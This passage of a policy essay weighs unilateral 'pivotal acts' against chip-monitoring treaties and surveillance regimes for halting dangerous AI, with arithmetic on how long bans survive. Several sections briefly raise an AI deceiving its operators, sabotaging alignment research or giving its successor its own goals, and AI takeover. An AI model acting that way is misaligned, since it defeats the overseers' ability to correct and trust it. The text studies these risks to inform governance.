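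In the discussion under Critch's post, Bensinger estimated that if the future is saved, there is a 2–5% chance that pivotal processes will be what saves it. A commenter who expected smoother change gave planned pivotal acts about the same chance. Each thought the other was mainly preparing for a future that wouldn't happen.

Even smooth progress can leave very little time to prepare. A reviewer of Christiano's post suggested modelling AI ability as the higher of two curves, each of which rises without limit as it nears a fixed date. Suppose ordinary AI-assisted research follows 1/(10 − t), where t is in years, and a new kind of AI, designed to improve itself, follows 0.2/(6 − t). The first curve rises without limit as year 10 approaches, and the second does so as year 6 approaches. The second starts at a third of the level of the first and catches up in year 5, when both stand at 0.2. Ability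 doesn't jump then, but it begins to rise five times as fast, and the date of unlimited growth is one year away instead of five. A coalition that had planned for the first curve would lose four years of preparation.

Rivals have so far kept catching up with the leader within months, which supports Christiano's view. But Bensinger expects a break when AI can do research by itself, so several years of close competition before that point are only weak evidence against him.

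### Does anyone coordinate?

Critch argues that an AI company doesn't need to do everything itself. Before it has AGI, it will have other surprising systems that it can show to influential outsiders, who can then help regulate the technology. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, replied that the world hadn't banned gain-of-function research, in which biologists make viruses more dangerous to study them. Regulators had plenty of ideas for a ban, and the researchers had already demonstrated frightening results. This research should also have been easier to regulate than AI, because everyone knows what a plague is and nobody expects to make a fortune from the research. Yudkowsky told Critch to get gain-of-function research banned before talking about the much harder job of regulating AI.

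One reply in the same discussion was that gain-of-function research threatens individuals more than governments, whereas an AI that could plainly overthrow a government would alarm the people with the power to ban it. Wentworth later wrote that he should lose some credit for the objection. There was still no ban on research into more capable AI, and he didn't expect one, but he thought the world had moved "at least marginally closer" to governments stopping it over the previous year.

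By late 2026, OpenAI's leaders were themselves proposing limits on AI. On 22 November, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay calling for them. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026) reported that the limits could rest partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Eight days later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed that the leading companies agree on how far AI may surpass people. Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reported that companies would need safeguards in place before each step up. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control of its future. Faisal's *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans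 in Control* (2026) explained that they would let the limits loosen as safety techniques improve and people become more capable.

The yardstick would make a treaty depend on a small difference in test results. OpenAI tests its models on its own private code, which it keeps out of their training. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that the logarithm of perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and that models began to solve open mathematical problems when it reached about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, GPT-3.5's uncertainty about the next fragment of code was equivalent to choosing among about 2.7 equally likely options, compared with about 2.1 for the later models. An easier sample of code could produce the same drop.

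Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December with his own company's figures. Each company measures perplexity on its own code, so nobody can compare the results. Kaplan also argued that a cap on perplexity would restrict only pretraining, and that companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, a later stage in which developers reward a model for good results. He thinks that may be more dangerous. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, have nearly the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of ability, and the whole difference came after pretraining.

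All this is better evidence for coordination than Wentworth had in 2022. OpenAI also says it paused training and evaluation of its top models in September, which hurt its competitive position. But the proposal isn't an agreement, and The Rupture Brief notes that Altman and Brockman name no outside verifier or government overseer. An inspector can at least measure the power a large training run draws, but nobody outside a company can check its score on secret code. Kaplan's reply does raise the idea of placing outside evaluators inside the companies.

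Voluntary limits, even well-checked ones, would bind only the companies that accepted them. Everyone else could catch up while those companies waited for better safeguards, so the limits would need a monitoring regime to protect the cautious companies' lead.

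## Does monitoring avoid the political dangers of a unilateral act?

A monitoring regime strong enough to protect the cautious companies' lead could also abuse its power. Some critics fear that monitoring would create a surveillance state, and others fear that a pivotal act would let one company seize control of the world. Both plans raise the same questions about who gains power, who can refuse, what happens if the people in charge are wrong, and whether anyone can undo the step.

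### The effects of planning an act

In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), Critch argues that a developer that plans to shut down all its rivals does harm long before it has an AI that could do so. He means acts such as hacking into competitors' computers, destroying their hardware with tiny robots, or threatening them until they close. A laboratory with such a plan has to hire people who will tolerate hostility towards the rest of the world, and those people will struggle to work with other institutions in good faith. As the team grows, newcomers who question the plan start to look like possible traitors. If the team gets a powerful technology, it will feel pressure to use it before competitors can defend themselves.

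Rivals would probably hear about the plan from people who left the laboratory. The rivals would fear for their property and even their safety, since an attack on their hardware might go wrong and hurt them. Critch expects them to race harder and take more risks as a result. He had met at least a dozen people who seriously supported such acts, though he thought the successful AI companies did not.

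Critch would like humanity to have some way of disabling hardware by force in an emergency, for example if an irresponsible country were building AGI unsafely. But he doesn't want AI developers to prepare it, and he doesn't want an AGI to carry it out, because the AGI might be deceiving its operators. Inspectors with a legal right to close data centres come much closer to what he wants.

Wentworth replied that Critch had listed the harms of planning to act alone without comparing them with the alternative. He thought one developer acting alone was several orders of magnitude more likely to succeed than governments acting together, which would outweigh the harm done by planning. Critch answered that the act can't be separated from what leads up to it, so the fear and panic beforehand have to count. Another commenter doubted that such plans would make the race much worse, since developers already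 have many reasons to race. That is probably true of companies, but a government that learned of a plan to destroy its data centres would have a new and much stronger reason to race.

The blogger Scott Alexander takes a position between these two. He thinks that building an organisation around a pivotal act is probably unwise, but that a developer who turns out to be able to perform one should do it, because somebody else will soon be able to kill everyone. This approach avoids years of plotting, but the developer would have to improvise, and rivals would have much the same reason to be afraid if the principle became widely known.

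### Enough power to rule

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano notes that many proposed pivotal acts give a laboratory overwhelming military power, which it then uses for a limited policy such as restricting powerful computers. The laboratory could use the same power to dictate a new world order. States would correctly see this as a threat to their existence, and Christiano expects them to respond much more strongly and effectively than Yudkowsky assumes. A promise to interfere only with computers would not reassure them, because nobody could enforce it.

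Yudkowsky has conceded much of this. In the discussion after his first debate with Ngo, a reader asked whether he expected a major government to back the team that melted the GPUs. If not, the reader thought, the nearest authorities would arrest the team and force it to use the AI for other goals. Yudkowsky agreed that machines able to find and melt GPUs all over the Earth could probably melt other things too, or threaten to. He didn't see how the world would realistically reach that position, even if someone had solved alignment. He expected that no owner of a big AI laboratory, and no government where one was based, would knowingly go along with a pivotal act. The best he could suggest was that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, might form an isolated team or make an emergency pact with Singapore.

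He still thought the political problem "looks a lot less impossible" than alignment. He could imagine Hassabis making such a pact, but he couldn't see how anyone would safely align the AI that carried out the act. Since he considers alignment nearly hopeless, the political problem could still be very hard. The reader doubted that Singapore's backing would be enough, because larger governments would be tempted to seize the AI from a small state that had just destroyed a lot of other people's property. The reader also worried that someone might solve alignment unexpectedly and find that nobody had worked on the politics.

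The act would also be hard to reverse. Yudkowsky wanted the machines to keep preventing new GPU clusters, which would suspend AGI development "indefinitely pending an unlock". Whoever controlled the unlock would decide when AI development resumed, and for whom. If the machines also destroyed hospital computers, or the danger were smaller than the team believed, everyone else could only ask the team to stop.

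### Bostrom's vulnerable world

The best-known argument for pervasive monitoring is about dangerous technology in general, rather than mainly AI. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. A black ball is a technology that by default devastates the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put it back. Suppose anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and batteries. If one person in a million wanted to destroy a city and nothing could deter them, there would be about 8,000 such people in the world. Even if police caught 99.9% of them, the remaining eight would each destroy a city.

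Bostrom concludes that people could survive some black balls only with more thorough policing and stronger global governance than they have now. The policing would have to stop almost anyone from preparing a forbidden act. The governance would have to make every state take part, including states that refuse to watch their citizens because their constitutions protect privacy. As an example of such policing, he imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones. AI interprets the recordings and alerts human officers to anything suspicious. He calculates that at about $140 per person a year, this could cover the whole world for less than 1% of world output.

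Bostrom lists several dangers of such a system and doesn't say whether anyone should build it. Despots could use it to protect themselves from rebellion. An intolerant majority could leave people with unpopular beliefs nowhere to hide. If followers of a harmful ideology captured a world government, they might never let anyone try an alternative. Even an unused system would be risky because a later government could switch it on, a danger he calls "turnkey totalitarianism". But he also points out that the system would take years to build, while a black ball might give only days of warning. A system built carefully in calm times might even reduce the risk of tyranny, if it kept people from building a worse one in a panic.

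AI fits this argument imperfectly. Bostrom's bomb-makers want to destroy a city, but someone hoping to get rich from AI could destroy the world with it. Many more than one person in a million might take that chance, so AI would be harder to police than his bombs if a laptop were ever enough to train it. For now AI is easier to police, because training it takes thousands of specialized chips, while the glass and batteries needed for his bombs are everywhere.

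The global governance Bostrom describes also needn't come from a treaty. He says that, in theory, a superpower dominant enough to impose order on everyone else in an emergency would be enough for the purposes of his hypothesis. Pervasive monitoring could therefore leave the world with much the same kind of ruler as a unilateral act would.

### Watching chips and watching people

A ban on advanced AI doesn't have to begin with anything like a freedom tag. *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that governments already have the power to ban dangerous technology, and that they regulate so many things that forbidding one more research programme would hardly matter. It adds that nuclear arms treaties didn't lead to totalitarianism and that the ban would also apply to governments. *How would stopping everyone be possible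 without installing spyware on every computer?* (2025) argues that if the world acts soon, it can simply cut off the supply of chips.

Alexander makes a similar case in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026). He defends Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040*, in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. Plan A would require chip factories, their customers and data centres to register and admit inspectors. Alexander compares this to the American rules on addictive medicines such as Xanax, which require factories and pharmacies to register and submit to inspections. Doctors complain about the forms, but a month's supply still costs $14. He guesses that the chip industry would move from about the 50th percentile of American industries to about the 95th in how annoying its regulation is.

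These answers are good while dangerous projects are large, but they become weaker as the projects shrink. The problem starts at roughly the size of the MIRI agreement's exemption, which covers 16 H100s. Inspectors can find clusters larger than that mainly by monitoring property. Sixteen H100s can do about 2 × 10^23 FLOP in a year, so once a run of that size is dangerous, a defector can complete it on chips that nobody has to register. The coalition could lower the limit, but if a single gaming card were enough for a dangerous run, inspectors would need to know what people did on their own computers at home.

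If a dangerous run takes 10^27 FLOP when the ban begins, the 16 chips would be enough for one after nearly 8 years at k = 3, or about 32 years at k = 1.3. A gaming card would be enough about 4 years later in the first case and 16 years later in the second. The book's website accepts that AI development on a laptop might be possible in ten years if chips and algorithms keep improving. Its assurance about government power therefore depends on the research ban working.

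States could postpone the problem by regulating consumer products instead of the people who own them. According to Alexander, Plan A estimates that training one frontier model would take 5–10% of all the phones and computers in the world, which nobody could use in secret. If production of consumer hardware were on course to double, Plan A would have states limit production or require chips that can't train AI. These rules would deal with growth in hardware better than with improvements in methods. At k = 3, training the same model three years later would take about 0.2–0.4% of those devices, many of which people would already own.

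The MIRI agreement also involves watching some people from the start, because inspectors would interview AI researchers to enforce the ban on research. This is much less intrusive than watching everyone. If an AI wrongly flagged one person in 10,000 each year, it would flag 3 of 30,000 researchers, but 800,000 of the world's 8 billion people. Each of these errors might lead to an arrest, rather than the visit that follows a false alarm about a warehouse.

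In the discussion of *AI 2040*, one reader proposed going further by limiting advanced AI knowledge to researchers with security clearances and making it a serious crime to pass it on. One of the plan's authors replied that this would have some benefits but would probably make it harder for the public to assess the risks, and that restricting speech is generally bad. Another participant pointed out that the American and Chinese governments would then both know about any extremely efficient method, and each could secretly use it. So secrecy might keep a discovery from small defectors while still giving the two most powerful states access to it.

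The table compares a unilateral act with the two kinds of monitoring.

| | Unilateral act | Treaty that watches chips | Regime that watches everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gains power? | One developer, or the state that seizes its AI | Mainly the United States and China | Whoever runs the system |
| Who can refuse? | Nobody | The two founders; others risk sanctions or force | Hardly anybody |
| What if the operators are wrong? | They do the damage before anyone can object | They close a harmless data centre or miss a dangerous one | They arrest innocent people or miss a dangerous one |
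| Can people undo it? | Only if the operators agree | Yes, by negotiation or withdrawal | Perhaps not, if opponents can't organise in private |

Monitoring chips is by far the least politically dangerous option, partly because it leaves room to refuse. Its main weakness is that this freedom to refuse also makes it easier for a founder to defect. A regime that went on to monitor everyone would bring back most of the political dangers of a unilateral act.

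### A tyranny that needs few helpers

Past tyrannies needed many willing people. In 1989, the East German secret police had about 90,000 employees and nearly 200,000 informers in a country of 16 million, or roughly one person in 60. At that rate, spying on the whole world would take more than 130 million people, any of whom might warn a friend, talk to a journalist or refuse an order. In October 1989, the security forces in Leipzig let some 70,000 demonstrators march, and the Berlin Wall fell a month later.

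AI could do most of this work. In the earlier example, it replaced nearly 1.2 million analysts, who might have objected if the regime had started to look for political opponents. Bostrom's freedom tags still involve human officers, but if AI also decided which alerts to act on and drones made the arrests, a small group could run the whole system. Opponents couldn't plan in secret, and it wouldn't matter if soldiers refused to shoot. Such a government could last far longer than earlier tyrannies. A regime that could reliably prevent AGI for centuries would have to be more stable than any state so far, which would make it very hard to remove if it became cruel.

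A unilateral act carries this danger from the first day, because a team with its own nanomachines doesn't need clerks or soldiers. A treaty relies at first on the inspectors, courts and armed forces of several countries, and the danger grows as AI replaces them. A coalition therefore has a political reason to leave decisions and raids to people even where machines would be quicker, though the delay may let a fast defector finish before it is stopped.

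Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement "creates some pathways for authoritarian risk", but think the current trajectory is riskier. They have a point, because without a ban, would-be tyrants could get much more capable AI for surveillance and propaganda. But today's models can already read and sort people's messages, and the agreement would let governments keep using them.

### Safeguards

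Shared control is the most obvious protection. Bostrom suggests designing a surveillance system that works only with the permission of several independent parties. Suppose each member of a council has a 10% chance of agreeing to an abuse and a 10% chance of blocking a proper inspection, independently of the others. If two members must both agree, 1% of proposed abuses go through, but 19% of proper inspections fail. If five members decide by majority, both figures fall below 1%.

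The MIRI agreement starts with the two-member version. The council could expand, but Scher and colleagues want to limit how many parties must consent, so that it can respond quickly. The founders might also resist letting smaller states outvote them. The members' choices would not be fully independent either, since the United States and China might both like to keep everyone else short of chips.

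Published rules would help people who want to obey them. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky defends state force when it is "predictable, predicted, avoidable, and avoided". He admits that a bullet does just as much damage when someone in uniform fires it, but people can learn a state's rules and avoid its force. He adds that wars have started because a government misread a warning, as Hitler may have done with Britain's promise to defend Poland. A treaty with a stated limit on chips can meet Yudkowsky's standard, but a secret plan to melt the world's GPUs can't. The coalition would still have to keep some things secret, such as which buildings it will inspect next.

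Rules also have to specify who settles disputes. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A would let the United States and China cripple each other's computing power but gives them no procedure for settling disagreements first. In one passage of the scenario, the American president and Xi Jinping bargain, threaten and yell at each other until they agree. One of the plan's authors replied that even this would be much better than the present situation and invited critics to propose something better.

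The same critique makes a stronger objection about data. Inspectors under Plan A would be physically able to read nearly everything people ask AI to do, and its author expects the whole economy to run on AI by then. The plan would forbid companies to keep records of some private use, but if developers used all the computing power it allows, only about a millionth of it would have the full privacy guarantee. Governments could also drop the privacy rules and keep the rest of the plan. The plan's author answered that Plan A could still work with far more private use, and that the surveillance risk would be worse under most of the other proposed plans.

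Another commenter thought that any plan for spreading power has a similar version that concentrates it, and that the governments carrying out the plan would prefer that version. Rivalry between the United States and China gives some protection, since neither wants the other to read its citizens' messages. But each might be happy to read those of its own citizens, and the other would have little reason to object.

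The best way to limit the data that monitoring collects is to use instruments that can record only what it needs. A power meter can show that a data centre is probably training a model, but it can't read anyone's conversations, whoever controls it. Lie detectors are at the other extreme. *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* favours speeding up their development, along with AI audits that preserve privacy. A reliable lie detector might let a few officials prove that their country had no secret project, but a government could also use it on every civil servant and opposition politician.

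Expiry dates would make a government justify its powers again, but they don't always work. The 2001 US Patriot Act set several surveillance powers to lapse after four years, but Congress made most of them permanent and kept renewing others until 2020. If the whole treaty had an expiry date, defectors would also know when to have their chips ready. The coalition could avoid this by leaving the limits on chips in force and putting short expiry dates only on powers to watch people. Those powers would lapse unless several governments, including some without large AI companies of their own, voted to renew them.

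## Must monitoring work forever, or only long enough?

A treaty whose limits on chips never expire has to hold for as long as somebody could build a dangerous AI. This is hard because small risks add up. Let p be the chance that a defector builds such an AI in a given year. If p stays the same, the treaty's chance of lasting n years is (1 − p)^n. At 1% a year, it has an 82% chance of lasting 20 years, a 37% chance of lasting 100, and about a 1 in 23,000 chance of lasting 1,000.

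No constant risk, however small, leaves any chance of lasting forever. If the risk changes from year to year, that chance is

(1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × (1 − p₃) × …

When the yearly risks are small, this product is close to e^−(p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + …). The product stays above zero only if the yearly risks add up to a finite number and no single year's risk is 100%.

For example, suppose the risk of the regime failing is 1% a year for the first decade, 0.5% a year for the second, and keeps halving every ten years. The yearly risks add up to 10% + 5% + 2.5% + … = 20%, so the regime has about an 82% chance of lasting forever. The table compares this with a constant risk and a rising one.

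| Yearly risk of failure | Lasts 20 years | Lasts 50 years | Lasts 100 years | Lasts forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 1% | 82% | 61% | 37% | 0 |
| Starts at 1%, halves every decade | 86% | 82% | 82% | 82% |
| Starts at 1%, doubles every decade | 74% | 4% | 0 | 0 |

The second row would be hard for an institution to achieve, because the yearly risk would have to fall to about 1 in 100,000 after a century. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* mentions that American aviation rules allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure condition per flight-hour. An aircraft that flew non-stop for a year at that limit would run a risk of about 1 in 114,000. The regime would therefore have to become roughly as reliable as an airliner, and then keep improving. Aviation became this safe partly by investigating crashes, but if Yudkowsky is right about what a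 successful defector would do, nobody would be left to investigate the regime's first complete failure.

Monitoring also only needs to keep the accumulated risk low until the danger ends, which is an easier test than working forever. If the risk of failure were 1% in the first year, half of 1% in the second, a third of 1% in the third, and so on, the sum would be infinite and the regime would certainly fail eventually. But it would have an 87% chance of lasting a million years.

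### What could lower the risk, and what raises it

Several things could make the risk fall for a while. Hidden chips wear out, and inspectors learn from the defectors they catch. The few thousand people who know how to improve AI methods grow old without training many successors. Governments might also come to treat the ban as normal, as they do the ban on chemical weapons.

But better methods raise the risk over time by reducing the hardware needed to build a dangerous system. Even if a research ban slows progress to 1.3-fold a year, a thousandfold margin lasts only about 26 years by the earlier formula, unless the coalition also shrinks hidden capacity. The risk might then be low for two decades and rise steeply in the third, when a warehouse of old chips becomes enough to build such a system, so a good record in the first twenty years would be weak evidence about the next ten.

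The regime's success could weaken it too. If no disaster happens for thirty years, voters may decide that the danger was exaggerated, and the people who negotiated the treaty will have retired. If each new American president has a 5% chance of abandoning the treaty, it has a 77% chance of surviving five presidents, not counting the risk from Chinese leaders or defectors.

Nobody knows the yearly risk that a monitoring regime will fail, and this uncertainty matters more over long periods. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 3%. The regime then has a 76% chance of lasting 20 years and a 48% chance of lasting 100. Using the average risk of 1.55% would give 73% and 21%. The average understates the chance of lasting a century because it leaves out the possibility that the yearly risk is only 0.1%. But no such regime has ever existed, so there is no evidence yet about which risk is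 the real one.

### Buying time for smarter people

Yudkowsky and Soares do not rely on monitoring lasting forever. *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, a page on their book's website, answers "No," because either researchers will eventually find much more efficient ways to make AI or some rogue actor will get around the ban. The page therefore treats a ban as giving people time to find another way out of the danger.

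The page's preferred off-ramp is to use biotechnology to make people much more intelligent. It argues that the main obstacle to aligning a superintelligence is that scientists rely on trial and error, which doesn't work when the first serious error kills everyone. The enhanced researchers would have to judge their own ideas so well that they would never expect an engineering project to finish on time and within budget unless it would. The page calls this the best plan its writers can think of that "maybe has a chance of working in real life". It says some of the technology is beginning to exist and poses no serious risk to the world.

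It also argues against a permanent ban, even if people could maintain one. Such a ban would probably require draconian control of what people think and do, and the writers want humanity's descendants to explore the stars and become whatever they wish.

An off-ramp makes the arithmetic much easier. If it has a constant yearly chance q of arriving, and the regime has a constant yearly chance p of failing, the off-ramp comes first with a probability of roughly

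q / (p + q).

With p at 1% and q at 5%, this is about 83%. Halving p, the risk of failure, raises it to 91%, and so does doubling q, the chance of the off-ramp. A coalition that spends all its money on inspectors and none on an off-ramp is therefore probably wasting some of it.

Genetic enhancement fits this formula badly, however, because its yearly chance of success would be close to zero for decades. Suppose the first enhanced children are born ten years into the ban, start doing research at 25 and need ten more years to solve alignment. The regime then has to last 45 years, and with a 1% yearly risk of failure, it has a 64% chance of lasting that long. Enhancing adults would be quicker, if anyone found a way to do it.

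Very clever people would also be good at inventing cheaper ways to train AI. A footnote on the page raises a related problem with research on existing language models. Understanding how these models work might eventually let people design an AI deliberately instead of growing one by training. But the writers expect that long before then, a partial understanding would let people build much more efficient AIs without being able to align them. So some of the research that the ban is meant to make time for could shorten that time. The coalition would have to keep such findings secret, even from most of its own scientists.

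### Has Yudkowsky changed his mind?

The website, like item 4 of the 2022 list, says that restraint only postpones the deadline. The idea that better minds with more time could solve alignment is not new for Yudkowsky either. The fifty fast-running researchers in the Arbital entry were supposed to do that.

In 2021 he said that bombing every semiconductor factory would not be pivotal, because people would rebuild them within a generation. That is harder to reconcile with the website's current aim of holding AI back for multiple decades, which is about a generation. One possible explanation is that a delay is worth much more if people have a plan for using it. A world with a treaty could run a programme to enhance human intelligence, whereas a world recovering from a nuclear attack on its factories would hardly be doing so.

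The other explanation is that he gave up on a developer aligning an AGI and using it for a pivotal act. If nobody can align an AGI, the remaining hope is to stop AI until people are better at alignment. MIRI's turn to international agreements in 2023 fits this explanation. His view of what delay can achieve by itself therefore seems not to have changed, but his recommendation has changed a great deal. In 2022 he thought an AI developer should carry out the drastic act, and now he and Soares want governments to stop AI.

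### Letting supervised AI do the research

The main rival plan is for developers to use the time to improve AI slowly, under close supervision, and have it do much of the alignment research. The AI Futures Project's Plan A is based on this idea. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the group thinks people can only delay superintelligence, not prevent it. A regime that began in 2026 with a 1% yearly risk of failure would have about an 87% chance of lasting until 2040, the plan's target date.

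The argument for temporary monitoring is that some years of delay are more useful than others. The AI Futures Project holds that time is most valuable late in AI development, when smarter AIs can help with alignment and governance. A year of delay with today's models gives human researchers one more year to work, while a year with a much better model might give them the work of thousands of assistants and a system closer to superintelligence to study.

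Whether a controlled advance beats a complete halt depends on how much danger the advance adds. Suppose, with invented figures, that people alone would need 40 years to solve alignment, and people with AI would need 12. A halt with a 1% yearly risk of failure has a 67% chance of lasting 40 years. The controlled advance has the same chance of lasting 12 years if its yearly risk is 3.3%. So the advance is the better plan if improving and using the AI adds less than about 2.3 percentage points to the yearly risk.

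Staying below that could be difficult. The AI Futures Project's plan for American regulation gives an example in which the government allows each company to run a 1% risk of existential catastrophe every month. Three such companies would together reach a 40% risk in 17 months, whereas a monitoring regime with a 1% annual risk would take 51 years. The group calls this threshold enormously high and chose it for a United States that is trying to stay ahead of China, so an international plan could move more slowly and aim for a much lower risk. But the example shows how quickly a controlled advance could undo the reduction in risk that monitoring had achieved.

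Sceptics object that any AI able to do the hard parts of alignment research is already dangerous, which restates Yudkowsky's dilemma about weak pivotal acts. Alignment research is a better task to give an AI than nanotechnology, because it doesn't require the AI to build or attack anything. However, an AI that understands how to give other AIs goals could deliberately give its successor the wrong ones. People might not notice, because an alignment method can work on every system they dare to test and still fail on a superintelligence.

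The AI Futures Project proposes that companies do AI research only with models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier, partly to delay when an AI could sabotage the research and align the next model to itself. It also wants companies to use safer but less efficient designs, such as AIs whose reasoning people can read, and to withdraw a model if they catch it misbehaving. These measures would help most with an AI that misbehaves often enough for people to catch it.

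In a discussion with people who preferred a complete halt, one supporter of Plan A thought developers could plausibly control AIs moderately better than people in certain fields, but wasn't confident. If developers couldn't control them, the coalition could stop and wait for enhanced humans instead. The supporter worried more about the length of a halt. In war games, regimes meant to last thirty years had often broken down, and a ban on most AI research would also slow research on alignment. Those who preferred a halt replied that the international body running the ban could approve particular experiments, or even new data centres, once independent researchers had agreed that a project needed them.

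With these concessions, the two plans begin in much the same way. Both need inspectors, limits on chips and an agreement between the United States and China, and both can change course later. They differ in what they permit by default. A controlled advance leaves the most capable AIs running in more places, with more people who know how to improve them, so defectors have more to steal. The AI Futures Project's American plan also has companies publish the results and most of the code of their safety research, so that none gains an advantage by passing off ordinary AI research as safety research. This is a clever way to police companies that don't much trust each other, but any improvements they published would also help a defector.

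Christiano's recent views also count against relying on the controlled advance straight away. In 2022 he expected AI to speed up alignment research greatly before it became uncontrollable. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that by November 2026 he thought AIs might take over within 6 to 12 months, and wanted a pause until alignment and security had greatly improved.

### Pressure from within

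Thomas Cederborg, who writes about which goals people should give a superintelligence, argues that people might still have little time even after every competitor has been stopped. He imagines an inventor called Dave who launches an AI that permanently shuts down all unauthorised AI projects, perhaps with the approval of the UN Security Council. Dave's AI also ensures that any superintelligence people build will have exactly the goals they choose for it. But they have to choose very soon, because of what Cederborg calls internal time pressure.

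One option on their list is to add up everyone's preferences after rescaling them so that each person's have the same variance, a measure of how widely numbers spread out. This option has a flaw that would be obvious if anyone explained it. The superintelligence would build a successor that reduces both suffering and the number of people. The successor would give everyone a long, pleasant life while gently changing their attitudes, and humanity would die out over a few dozen generations without anyone minding. The designers have added a final judge, a simulated mind that can veto the plan, but it is too anxious to object to a world in which everybody is happy. The option sounds fair, and it may win the political argument if nobody spots the flaw in time.

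Cederborg concludes that people should study these choices now instead of expecting plenty of time after a shutdown. Launching Dave's AI would still count as pivotal under the Arbital definition, because it would make a good outcome much more likely.

The scenario assumes the pressure without showing how strong it would be, but a real coalition would face a lot of it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, writes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. About 60 million people die each year, and under a thirty-year ban many of their families would believe a superintelligence could have saved them. Governments would also see superintelligence as a way to pay off their debts, and each founder of the coalition would wonder how much longer the other would wait.

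The regime also fails if the coalition ends its own ban too early. If each year defectors have a 1% chance of succeeding and the members have a 4% chance of giving up, the regime has only an even chance of lasting about 14 years. Better detection could at most remove the 1% risk from defectors. A controlled advance might relieve some of the pressure to end the ban, since people would get some of the benefits of better AI while they waited.

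### Anthropic's six weeks

Opinions differ widely on how much time people need. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) replies on behalf of the AI Futures Project that making the risk very small would take many years. The estimate on the book's website is multiple decades.

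A pause doesn't necessarily delay the danger by its own length. For example, on 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to Amodei, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the company wanted to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights, and no incident had prompted the decision. He calls six weeks "very substantial" when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

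In the AI Futures Project's model, according to Lifland, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though the group thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

The loss is small mainly because Anthropic delayed one training run and did not stop its research. Its staff can still look for better methods with the models they already have. If the new model would have made research 6% faster, going without it for 42 days loses about 2.5 days' work, though this calculation is much cruder than the group's model. The research that continues is also unusually fast. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by METR that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI.

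Pretraining is also only one way to improve a model. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think that today's pretrained models may already be good enough to become superhuman AI researchers through later stages of training. Such an AI could then probably build even better AIs.

The estimate measures only how long the danger is delayed and leaves out the benefit of preparing for it. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from pretraining and other work on more capable models to projects such as alignment. If their work makes the next model safer, the six weeks may be worth more than the 2 to 3 days suggest.

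Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on more capable AI. By Lifland's figures, this wait would matter more than the six-week pretraining delay if the company kept it up while AI took over its research. It would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Unlike the one-time pretraining delay, the wait applies to every new model, including those that earlier models help build.

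Amodei wants a law that would make every leading company wait 60 to 90 days. Gould and Bostock use the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Even the 60-day wait delays it by much less than a year because researchers keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Lifland's results come from the same forecasting model, so the two sets of results don't confirm each other. Lifland also warns that the uncertainty is high.

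### If everyone had to stop

Almost none of the reasons the estimate for Anthropic's delay is so small would apply to an enforced worldwide halt. The halt would cover later stages of training as well as pretraining. Under the MIRI agreement, it would also ban much of the research that Anthropic is continuing. Rivals couldn't use the time to catch up, and weaker developers would have no new frontier models to copy. If the halt stopped progress, each year of it would delay the danger by about a year.

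In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. That risk is a strong objection to a pause by one country. It applies to a worldwide halt only if the halt fails to bind those states, and the monitoring is meant to ensure that they comply.

A slowdown could still gain less time than it lasts. Larsen and colleagues warn of an overhang, a stock of better methods that people discover during a slowdown but are not yet allowed to use. When the limits end, or somebody breaks them, AI can improve very fast. Suppose a halt lasts ten years and research continues at a quarter of its normal pace. People would accumulate 2.5 years' worth of unused methods. If they applied them all as soon as the halt ended, the halt would have delayed AI progress by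 only about 7.5 years. If research had continued at full speed, there would have been hardly any delay. Lifting the limits gradually would help, as would stopping the growth in the number of chips.

Even a pause that is complete on paper leaves some gaps. The AI Futures Project suggests making companies use all their computing power to serve outside customers, leaving none to train frontier models. It notes that companies could still prepare training data in advance, and that their staff could keep finding ways to run existing models more cheaply. These gaps are small for a pause of a few months but would matter over decades.

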